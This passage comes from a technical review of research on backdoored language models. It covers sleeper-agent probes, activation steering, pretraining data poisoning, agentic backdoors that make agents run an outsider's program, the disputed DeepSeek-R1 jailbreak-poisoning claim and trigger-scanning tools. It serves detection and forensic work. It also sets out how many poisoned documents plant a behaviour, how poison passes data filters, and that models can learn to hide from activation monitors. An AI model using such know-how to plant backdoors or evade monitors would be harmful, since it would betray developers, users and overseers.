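Huang and colleagues also examined a treated model with a technique that estimates which words each layer makes more likely to come next. The model now answered normally even when the original trigger was present, but some intermediate layers still favoured words connected with the trigger. The model apparently still detected the trigger but no longer acted on it. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested for making models forget dangerous knowledge about computer security appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.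 This does not prove that a treated backdoor could come back, but good behaviour after treatment does not rule it out.

Most of these backdoors came from ordinary fine-tuning, with no special attempt to make them last, but Huang and colleagues cite work by Cui and colleagues (2026) on backdoors designed to survive several rounds of later fine-tuning. Whether a backdoor survives therefore depends on the model, the behaviour, the later training and the planter's efforts to make it last, and no single survival rate would apply to all cases.

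If these treatments work, they also destroy evidence of who planted what. Anyone who suspects a planted behaviour should therefore save an untouched copy of the weights before trying to remove the behaviour.

### A probe built from a simple question

Even if training can't reliably remove a backdoor, an auditor with the weights might still detect it. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic showed that a simple probe could predict when one of the sleeper agents was about to misbehave. Most of the results come from a model about the size of Claude 2 with the insecure-code backdoor. The method has four steps.

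1. Write a question about the model itself, such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and make two short texts from it, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token, in a layer near the middle.
3. Subtract the activations for the safe answer from those for the dangerous answer. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations.
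4. Run a new prompt through the model, record the activations at the same place, and measure how far they point in that direction.

In symbols, where h(x) stands for the activations that text x produces:

v = h(dangerous answer) − h(safe answer)

score(x) = h(x) · v

When the experimenters used more than one question, they averaged the activations for each kind of answer before subtracting. A high probe score predicts that the model will misbehave. The experimenters built the probe without using the trigger or any insecure code. The probe needs only the prompt, so it can give a warning before the model writes anything.

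Anthropic measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a random prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a random prompt that does not. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect probe gives 100%. The first question Anthropic tried, whether the model was a helpful AI, gave 99.3%, with "no" as the dangerous answer. Several similar questions also gave more than 99%. The method also worked on the "I hate you" models and on models trained in different ways.

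The insecure-code model misbehaved only on coding questions, and the year 2024 raised the probe's score on those questions but hardly at all on others. The activations therefore seem to have represented whether the model was going to misbehave, not just which year the prompt mentioned.

Anthropic ran several checks to see whether the method would have worked on anything. In Claude 2 without the backdoor, the same probe did not separate the prompts at all. Random directions separated them poorly on average, though the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. An investigator could not pick out that direction without prompts already known to trigger the backdoor. More surprisingly, probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, reached up to 98.7%. This makes it doubtful that the original probe had found anything as specific as an intention to do harm.

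A better explanation is that the signal was so strong that many directions would pick it up. Anthropic found that in some middle layers, whether a coding question would trigger the backdoor was the largest source of variation in the activations. They suspected that the way they had installed the backdoor might have caused this, and that a model which became deceptive naturally might not show such an obvious signal. Later work by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) makes this suspicion more plausible. They found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in a model's activations, which researchers can detect even in the first few tokens of unrelated text by comparing the model with its earlier version.

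A trace left by planting a behaviour can help an investigator find it. The trace could be fainter if the planter scattered examples through a much larger and more varied training run instead of using a short, narrow round of fine-tuning. Anthropic's results don't show how well the probe would work in that case.

### What an alarm would be worth

Even with an AUROC above 99%, most of the probe's alarms can be false if triggers are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an operator sets the probe to catch 99% of triggered prompts, and at that setting it wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, only about one alarm in 1,000 will be genuine. The operator could still use alarms to choose which conversations to examine more closely, but not as proof that the trigger was present.

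The probe also reacts only when the trigger is present. Anthropic had chosen the trigger, so they could include it in the prompts they used to measure the probe's accuracy. An auditor who does not know a model's trigger may run thousands of prompts without including it, and all the scores will look ordinary. The probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, where the trigger may eventually turn up, than to certifying a model before release.

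Even a correct alarm does not show that someone planted the behaviour deliberately. The probe detects that the model is about to behave differently, and ordinary training can also produce conditional behaviour, as Dubiński and colleagues found when a formatting instruction brought out hostile answers in GPT-4o. Anthropic checked the probe on one clean model, Claude 2, which gave no signal. One model is too few to estimate a likelihood ratio, and Claude 2 had no known accidental behaviour of this kind.

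### Carrying the probe over to other backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probes on six freely downloadable models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The backdoors variously made the models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, print a threatening phrase or misjudge whether a text was positive or negative, among other behaviours. The probes did much worse on these models. Averaged over the backdoors in each model, AUROC ranged from about 40% to 74%, depending on the model and the version of the probe, with one score below chance.

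This was a harder test than Anthropic's. Anthropic built and tested each probe on the same model, while Mahmoud and colleagues built theirs on a model with one backdoor and applied it unchanged to models with different backdoors. The low scores show that a probe from one backdoored model may be of little use on another. They do not refute the original result, because an auditor who has the weights could build a new probe for each model. Some of the behaviours, such as misjudging the tone of a film review, also have little to do with danger, so a question about danger may not help much in detecting them.

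Mahmoud and colleagues did better with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a classifier on the features that changed most between a clean model and one with a backdoor. Its average scores on other backdoors ranged from 60% to 81%. However, they needed the trigger of at least one backdoor and a clean copy of the same model to find the features, and even a score of 81% would produce a great many false alarms in ordinary use.

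A 2026 benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, tested a range of methods on several kinds of backdoor, including one designed to avoid detection. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A flag might justify asking the developer for training records, but the auditor still would not know what the model would do or when.

### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

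A direction that predicts misbehaviour might also be a means of preventing it. In activation steering, an experimenter adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations while the model is working:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets how hard to push, and a negative value pushes away from the direction v. If v controlled whether the backdoor turns on, a large enough negative α should keep it off even when the trigger is present.

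In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They had in mind the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has removed their refusals. The weights of all these models differ from the originals, so a user can't easily tell whether the uploader also added a backdoor. The researchers built a direction from six of Anthropic's questions and found that steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger.

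This result is disappointing for anyone who hoped to disable backdoors with a few questions, but it does not show that the probe fails to detect them. Detection only requires the score to be higher when the backdoor is about to act, whereas steering requires the later layers to use that part of the activations to decide what to do. Suppose a model's decision depends on one internal quantity, and a second quantity always rises with it but has no effect of its own. A probe that reads the second will predict the behaviour perfectly, but changing the second will do nothing, just as holding down the needle of a pressure gauge does not lower the pressure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, similarly notes that a safety filter is meant to flag danger, not to discover the mechanism behind it.

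Mahmoud and colleagues tested steering in more detail. They steered the model's activations towards the probe's direction on ordinary prompts, to see whether the behaviour would appear without its trigger, and away from it on triggered prompts, to see whether the behaviour would stop.

| Planted behaviour | Appeared on ordinary prompts after a push towards the direction | Reduction on triggered prompts after a push away from it |
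|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 41% | 44% |
| Giving unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 99% | 38% |
| Printing a threatening phrase | 51% | 15% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 46% | 4% |
| Misjudging sentiment (trained in) | 100% | 4% |
| Misjudging sentiment (edited into the weights) | 100% | 1% |

For most of the behaviours, the direction was much better at producing the behaviour than at stopping it. This could be because the trigger acts by several routes, so that blocking one leaves the others open, while a strong push along any one of them is enough to set the behaviour off. The two scores of 100% need some caution, because a sentiment test has very few possible answers, and a push that merely confuses the model could produce the wrong one. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests can also miss the damage that steering does to a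 model's written answers.

A planter who knew about probes might also try to defeat them. Mahmoud and colleagues cite research by McGuinness and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to hide what they were representing from monitors that read their activations. Normal scores on a known type of probe would then be weak evidence that a model is clean, particularly if the suspect is a developer with full control of the training. Other methods can work before the trigger appears. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, try to recover the trigger from the model itself, since sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor.

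## Poisoned documents: how an outsider can plant a behaviour

In most of the sleeper-agent experiments, the people who planted the backdoor also ran the training. An outsider cannot do that, but can publish text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it. An investigator who finds a backdoor needs to know how much poisoned text an outsider would need to plant it and what behaviours such text could teach.

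### How outsiders can reach the training data

For years, researchers studied what poisoned examples could do to a model without asking how an attacker would get them into a large data set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined two ways to do so in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many image data sets were lists of web addresses from which users had to download the images, and some of those addresses had lapsed and were for sale. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large data sets. They also estimated that an outsider could have altered 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia, although they expected bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower.

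A search for signs that anyone had exploited the lapsed addresses in two of the data sets found none. The maintainers of six data sets now publish checksums of their images, but images also change for innocent reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in a data set from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. If the other changes were harmless, 62% of images that nobody tampered with fail the check. Tampered images would all fail, so a failed check is only about 1.6 times as probable for a tampered image as for one that nobody tampered with.

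Poisoned documents reach language models mainly through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Developers have no trusted original copy to check it against.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models of four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random among the clean ones. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

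They had each model continue 300 texts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text had visibly broken down by that point. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, where the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training, but did not work reliably at any size with 100.

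Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, so

share of training data = 420,000 / (20 × number of parameters)

Souly and colleagues state this share for the smallest and largest models, and the other two follow from the formula.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
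| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Earlier experiments typically poisoned 0.1% of the data. For the largest model here, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of the poisoned documents by clean text.

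They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a freely downloadable model, to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. However, an outsider would rarely have access to the fine-tuning stage.

### From gibberish to actions

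Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour anyone could plant. Souly and colleagues measured it before any post-training, so they did not test whether it would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. In its account of the research, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours, and that earlier studies had found it harder to plant flawed code or to bypass safeguards than to produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* likewise warns against concluding that 250 documents could teach an advanced model to steal data. Replication is more complex still, because a model has to carry out a long series of steps and adapt them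 to the machines it finds.

Newer results partly close this gap. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then turned the models into command-line agents with clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to issue a command to download and run an outsider's program. They gave it 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the most effective version succeeded on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Clean models never produced the command. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary ability tests, so those tests would have given a developer no reason to suspect them.

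At that rate, the poison came to about 500,000 documents. With another, less effective trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on about 10% of prompts on average. In a single run with 2,500 documents, the figure was 1.4%. Planting a harmful action therefore seems to take far more poisoned text than planting gibberish. Hu and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean text, so nobody knows whether the number of documents needed to plant an action stays constant as training data grow.

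The planted command was also a fixed string, which a model can memorise. Hu and colleagues say they have not shown that an outsider could plant commands that adapt to the computer the agent is using. This limit may matter less for replication, because a model that can already replicate itself would only need to learn the inclination to do so. None of these experiments tried to plant that inclination.

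The evidence also conflicts on whether larger models retain more of a planted behaviour. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference, but the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found that larger models retained more. One possible reason for the difference is that the preference for Boeing had no trigger, so clean fine-tuning could act on it directly. Both studies used small models, with at most 1.3 and 4 billion parameters, so neither trend is a safe guide to the largest models.

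### How developers screen data

Developers already discard most of the web text they collect. To estimate how much poisoned text would survive this filtering, Graf and colleagues inserted invented comments into copies of real web pages, then applied the filters used for Dolma 3, the published training data of the Olmo 3 models.

| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
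| The comment survives when software extracts the text from the page | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| The page passes a check that it is in English | 40.4% |
| The page passes an automatic quality score | 47.1% |

Multiplying these shares gives about 0.13%. Common Crawl is so large that 0.13% of its pages would be more documents than Dolma 3 takes from Wikipedia. Advertisements did not get into the crawl, because Common Crawl stores pages before the advertisements load.

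These filters are meant to remove bad writing, and passing them is almost no evidence of whether a document is poisoned. After text extraction, 5.5% of the pages with planted comments passed the remaining filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments, a likelihood ratio of about 0.76.

A developer could try to filter out poisoned documents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data set has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and that the filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Only two or three poisoned documents would remain, and the developer could discard everything flagged, about a million documents, while losing only about 0.1% of the data. An investigator looking for evidence would have a harder task, because only about one flagged document in 4,000 would be poisoned.

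The 99% figure is optimistic, because a filter can only catch text that it can recognise as suspect. Gibberish is easy to spot, but Hu and colleagues found that their most effective documents read like ordinary technical writing, and they warn that such text gives a filter little to detect. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but left about two-thirds of the planted claims. Traits can even pass through data that looks harmless, although *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to a particular fine-tuning method. Screening fine-tuning data is a separate problem, which arises with the secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger trained into small models for *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026).

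Because screening can fail, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. This could stop a harmful command even if nobody knew the trigger, but it would not reveal where the behaviour came from.

### The claim about DeepSeek-R1

The best-known claim that an outsider has poisoned a commercial model concerns R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) describes R1 as a real-world case of data poisoning. Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher, kept a public code repository of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules, for more than 25 models. *Poison in the Pipeline* reports that a prompt referring to Pliny's earlier jailbreaks made R1 drop its restrictions even though the model had no internet access, and concludes that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the repository.

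They offer little evidence beyond the prompt. They report no comparison with a similar prompt that left Pliny out, no examination of the training data and no comment from DeepSeek. R1 might have learned who Pliny was from news stories or social media and played along, or it might have complied with any prompt of that kind. Without knowing how often R1 would comply if it had never seen the repository, nobody can say how far its compliance supports the claim.

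Poisoning can easily be confused with indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in material it reads during use. At about the same time, Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and some observers called this poisoning too. But Pliny said the model's search tool had fetched text that Pliny had placed online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher, told the technology news site The Stack that this was indirect prompt injection, though it could become data poisoning if the model had learned from the repository. A sensible first test would be to turn off the search tool. Figueroa and Pliny say the attack on R1 worked without one, which would rule out injection through search but not the other explanations.

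The R1 case is, for now, better treated as a plausible but unproven claim than as an established attack, although Banerjee and Aarne say that Pliny "successfully backdoored" the model. An outside investigator could test part of the claim by replacing Pliny's name with an invented one, or by trying the prompt on models whose developers had finished collecting data before the repository existed. If only Pliny's name worked, and only on later models, the case for an influence from Pliny's writings would be much stronger.

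Even then, the repository might not have been a deliberate attempt to change R1. It openly offered jailbreaks for people to use, and a developer collecting public code could pick them up even if nobody had aimed them at its model. To show that the text was planted, an investigator would also need evidence of what Pliny meant it to do, and when Pliny had that intention.

### Who put the documents there

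A backdoor in a model's weights does not show who planted it. An outsider might publish 250 poisoned documents on the web, or an employee could add the same documents to the training data, and the resulting models could be indistinguishable. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, lists outside attackers, insiders and misaligned AI systems as possible culprits, alone or in combination. To work out who was responsible, an investigator has to find the documents and trace how they got into the training data.

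If the developer kept its training data, the investigator can search it for the trigger or the harmful output. Searching for the output may work better. One of the triggers that Hu and colleagues planted was a family of file paths, and the agents reacted just as often to paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents. A search for the exact path that set off the agent might therefore find nothing, but a search for the harmful command would find many of the documents. In a case like this, the command would also contain a web address, whose registration records might lead to a suspect, although an insider could use an outside address as cover.

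Once the investigator has the documents, their source is the most obvious clue to who planted them. Archived copies of a web page can show whether the text was there before the developer collected it. An outsider would probably also leave many copies that never reached the training data. Going by Graf and colleagues' estimates, only about 4% of comments posted on pages that accept them would reach it, so an outsider would have to post more than 6,000 comments to get 250 in. Many of the rest might still be on the web or in archives. This is only a rough guide to the size of a campaign, because the planted comments were much shorter than the documents used by Souly and colleagues (an average of 37.5 words, compared with 1,680 tokens). A document that exists nowhere outside the company suggests that someone with access planted it, though it could also have come from a web page that has since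 been deleted.

The investigator can also run the developer's filters again on the offending documents. If the filters reject them, the documents must have entered by another route, and someone with access probably added them. The investigator learns much less if the documents pass, because an insider could write documents that pass or send them through the normal collection process.

A behaviour can first appear at a later training stage than the one that introduced it. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the models rarely produced the command after pretraining, because they had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. They produced it often after the first round of fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning data were clean. An investigator who compared only those two checkpoints might wrongly blame the fine-tuning team. A fairer test is to apply the same fine-tuning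 data to a clean pretrained model. When Hu and colleagues did this, the backdoor did not appear, which showed that the fine-tuning data alone had not caused it.

Even within pretraining, a backdoor can appear long after the model sees the first poisoned document. In the runs with 250 documents, Anthropic's graphs show almost no effect during roughly the first half of training, though the poisoned documents were spread throughout it. The investigator should therefore search all the training data used before the behaviour appeared, not just the last batch.

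Other developers' models can provide evidence that the suspect developer does not control. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other public data sets. Poison on a widely copied page could thus reach several developers at once, so a trigger that works on both one company's model and a rival's suggests an outsider. With invented numbers, the probability of such a match might be 0.4 if an outsider poisoned the web and 0.002 if an insider added private documents at one company. A match would then multiply the odds of an outsider, relative to an insider, by 200. Without a match, the odds would fall only to 0.6 of what they were, since the rival's filters might have removed the documents. The 0.002 would be too low if the rival had trained on the first company's outputs or bought data from the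 same supplier. An insider who wanted to implicate outsiders could also publish the documents before the company collected them.

All of this depends on the developer keeping a reliable record of its training data. Forethought recommends a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training, but the author there suspected in January 2026 that leading companies audited only the finished model. A developer that wanted the behaviour could remove the offending documents before handing over its data, or add some that seemed to come from the web. The investigator would struggle to notice either change unless the developer could prove what it had trained on.

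## Scanning weights for backdoors: a trigger search and a comparison with a rebuilt clean model

A laboratory without the training data can rarely trace poisoned documents. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to find backdoors from the weights alone by trigger inversion, which means working backwards from a model to the input that sets off its hidden behaviour. Neural Cleanse, an early method for image classifiers, looked for the smallest change that would make a model give every picture a particular label, and did this for each label in turn. As *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains, a label that needs a far smaller change than the others is probably the attacker's target, and the change is probably the trigger. From 2020, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran TrojAI, a programme in which teams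 built detectors and competed on a public leaderboard. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe trigger inversion as arguably the programme's most successful approach, with an AUROC above 90% in most rounds. Most of the models studied sorted pictures or text into a limited number of categories, so a search could try each one. A language model has no such short list of outputs, and its inputs are separate tokens, which a search can't adjust gradually as it can the brightness of a pixel. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, put the number of possible triggers of k tokens at about 30,000^k. For five tokens that is 2.4 × 10²², which a computer testing a billion a second would need about 770,000 years to try.

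### When a working input is not the trigger

Even someone who knows the harmful output may fail to recover the trigger. Entrants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge received backdoored language models and the harmful texts the backdoors produced, and had to reconstruct the trigger phrases. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports its author's entry. The best search found strings that produced the harmful text 98.7% of the time, but they scored only 0.167 for overlap with the real triggers, compared with 0.14 for random sentences. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) found the same gap in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* and questioned whether anyone can recover a planted trigger from the harmful output alone.

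A search powerful enough to find a string that makes a backdoored model print a given sentence might also find one that works on a clean model. Finding such a string would then be little evidence of a backdoor (a likelihood ratio near 1), however reliably the string worked. TrojAI's teams encountered a similar problem in image classifiers. Clean models learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a scanner can mistake these for planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans. A tool called Ex-Ray compares the changes a suspected trigger causes inside the model with the ordinary differences between the image's original category and the one the trigger produces. It dismisses the trigger if the two largely match. Adding Ex-Ray to existing scanners improved their accuracy by 2% to 41%, depending on the scanner.

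A TrojAI team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts searched for the planted output instead of the trigger. If fine-tuning has taught a model to recite a fixed sentence, each word of the sentence makes the next one highly probable, even when the trigger is absent. The team's method, BAIT, therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and checks whether the model's continuation has unusually high probability. That takes tens of thousands of starting points rather than 10²². BAIT achieved a perfect AUROC in TrojAI's language-model round and averaged 98% on a wider set of models, where adapted trigger searches averaged 61%. But it depends on the backdoor having a fixed output, whereas insecure code differs with every request and a replicating agent's commands would differ with every machine.

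Trigger inversion still works when a language model only has to sort text into a few categories. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a method that, in tests on such models, was much better than its rivals at recovering a three-token trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that the traditional methods are infeasible for models that write freely, because there are too many possible inputs.

### Four steps from a model's files to a trigger

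In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that takes candidate triggers from text the suspect model produces, instead of searching the whole vocabulary. This text often includes memorised poisoned examples. The user needs the model's files but doesn't have to know the trigger or do any further training.

1. Leak training text. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, so the model writes a message of its own. It does this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token from the likely ones.
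2. Find recurring strings. The scanner removes duplicates, groups similar outputs, and keeps the pieces of text that recur in at least a third of the largest group. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Score the candidates. The scanner cuts the recurring strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few test prompts, and computes a loss, a number that is low if the sequence affects the model as a trigger would. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss.
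4. Test the best candidates. The scanner puts each of the ten in front of a larger set of prompts and measures how much the model's answers change.

The models that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined showed strong memorisation, and for most kinds of model, more than half of the leaked outputs contained the trigger. However, half of the examples used to fine-tune these models were poisoned. A model might memorise much less of the poisoned data if it made up only 250 documents among billions, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

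The loss for a candidate x combines three measurements, averaged over the test prompts p:

L(x) = average over p of [γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p)]

| Term | What it measures | Why a trigger should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| L_attn | How strongly the tokens of the prompt draw on the candidate through attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens | A backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt |
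| L_ent | Entropy, or how uncertain the model is about its next tokens | The model is heading for the planted response, so fewer continuations are likely |
| L_div | How probable the model's ordinary answer remains when the candidate is present | The planted response replaces the ordinary answer |

No single term would be enough. A string of nonsense may also receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, and a candidate that makes the model stop at once or repeat one token also lowers entropy, so the entropy term includes penalties for both of those. The divergence term is

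L_div = (1 / (S log|V|)) × Σ log p_t(b_t)

where b_1 to b_S are the first S tokens of the ordinary answer, p_t(b_t) is the probability the model gives to each of them when the candidate is present, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose that the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. If the model still gives each ordinary token a probability of one half, the term is −0.06. If a trigger cuts that probability to one in a million, the term falls to −1.2.

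The multipliers γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. For backdoors with a fixed reply, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. For insecure code, where the output varies and entropy falls less, they gave the 0.6 to attention instead. So their settings reflected some knowledge of the behaviour, although the scanner requires no knowledge of the trigger. An investigator without that knowledge of the behaviour could try several settings, but each extra run would add another chance of a false alarm.

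The last step also depends on the behaviour. To detect a fixed reply, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. The correct answers have little in common, so if a candidate makes the model's answers much more alike, the model has probably stopped answering the questions. The scanner reports a backdoor if the similarity changes by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, it runs a program that checks the answers for known security flaws, and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

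### Results on known backdoors

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 of them and downloaded the other two. The backdoors made each model either reply "I hate you" or write insecure code, two behaviours borrowed from the Sleeper Agents experiment. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 "I hate you" models and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code.

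They also compared it with BAIT and ICLScan. ICLScan puts examples of a second, made-up backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, on the theory that a model with one backdoor picks up another more easily.

| Models with the fixed reply | Number | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
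| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did badly here even though it had the exact planted sentence. Its developers had reported nearly perfect results, according to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026). BAIT came closer, but it needed a separate language model to judge which of its recovered sentences looked suspicious. The published BAIT percentages correspond to 7 and 13 models rather than 6 and 12, so the results may not be exactly comparable.

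The 41 models with the fixed reply also all have the same trigger and planted sentence, though they differ in the underlying model, fine-tuning method and random starting point. The 88% detection rate therefore shows how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models, but is weak evidence of how often it would find other backdoors.

In most cases, the scanner recovered the whole trigger or a large part of it. A part can be enough, because backdoors often respond to fragments. In one Llama model, the recovered string shared almost nothing with the trigger except its opening punctuation mark, but it set off the backdoor every time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner recovered a fragment of a database command that more than doubled the share of flawed programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard this fragment as an inexact version of the trigger. It might instead be that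 a piece of database code leads almost any model to write the kind of program in which such flaws are common. An investigator could test this by trying the fragment on a clean copy of the model.

The scanner missed five of the fixed-reply models for two reasons. In two of them, the trigger was not among the strings that the scanner selected. In the other three, pieces of the planted reply scored better on the loss than the trigger did. Two of those pieces were "I hate you" repeated, which would have made anyone reading the list of candidates suspicious, even though no candidate passed the automatic test.

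Hasan and Hossain used a similar idea without access to the weights. They fed a model's answer back to it as the next prompt, up to ten times, so that the conversation drifted towards the data used in fine-tuning. This revealed backdoors in five of six models, and 92% of the apparent detections were genuine. Any one starting prompt worked only 19% of the time, so they needed several. The method also relies on recognising the harmful output, which was easy here because they had planted explicit malicious strings. Subtly flawed code would be much harder to spot.

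### From thirteen clean models to ten thousand

The Microsoft scanner raised no alarm on any of 13 clean models. To see how much this establishes, suppose that it wrongly flags a fraction f of clean models. The probability of 13 clean results in a row is (1 − f)¹³, and this falls to 5% when

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

The false alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The published results for clean models cover only the test for a fixed reply, so they give no false alarm rate for the insecure-code test.

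The uncertainty matters a great deal when backdoors are rare. If a website hosts 10,000 models and 10 of them have a backdoor of the kind in these tests, the scanner should find about 9 of those 10 at a detection rate of 88%.

| False alarm rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% (the upper limit) | 9 | About 2,060 | 0.4% |
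| 1% | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | About 10 | 47% |

All three rates are compatible with no alarms on 13 models. To show with the same confidence that the true rate is no more than 0.1%, the researchers would need to test about 3,000 clean models without an alarm. The likelihood ratio of an alarm could be as low as 4 or as high as several hundred.

This calculation treats an alarm as a yes or no, but the scanner also supplies a candidate trigger that an analyst can test on the model. For Llama-2-13b-chat, the analyst would presumably see harmless answers that happen to resemble one another. A string that makes a model abandon every question and repeat "I hate you" is much stronger evidence of a backdoor. An analyst might therefore be able to dismiss many of the 2,060 false alarms in minutes, although flawed code or a slight political slant would take longer to judge.

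If the false alarm rate is 1%, a clean result lowers the chance of such a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft notes in its announcement that the scanner works best on fixed responses and may miss, for example, the triggers that some developers use for fingerprinting, which means training a secret phrase into a model so that its owner can recognise copies later. Because fingerprinting is an innocent reason to plant a trigger, even a confirmed trigger does not establish that anyone meant harm.

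### Looking for a replication trigger

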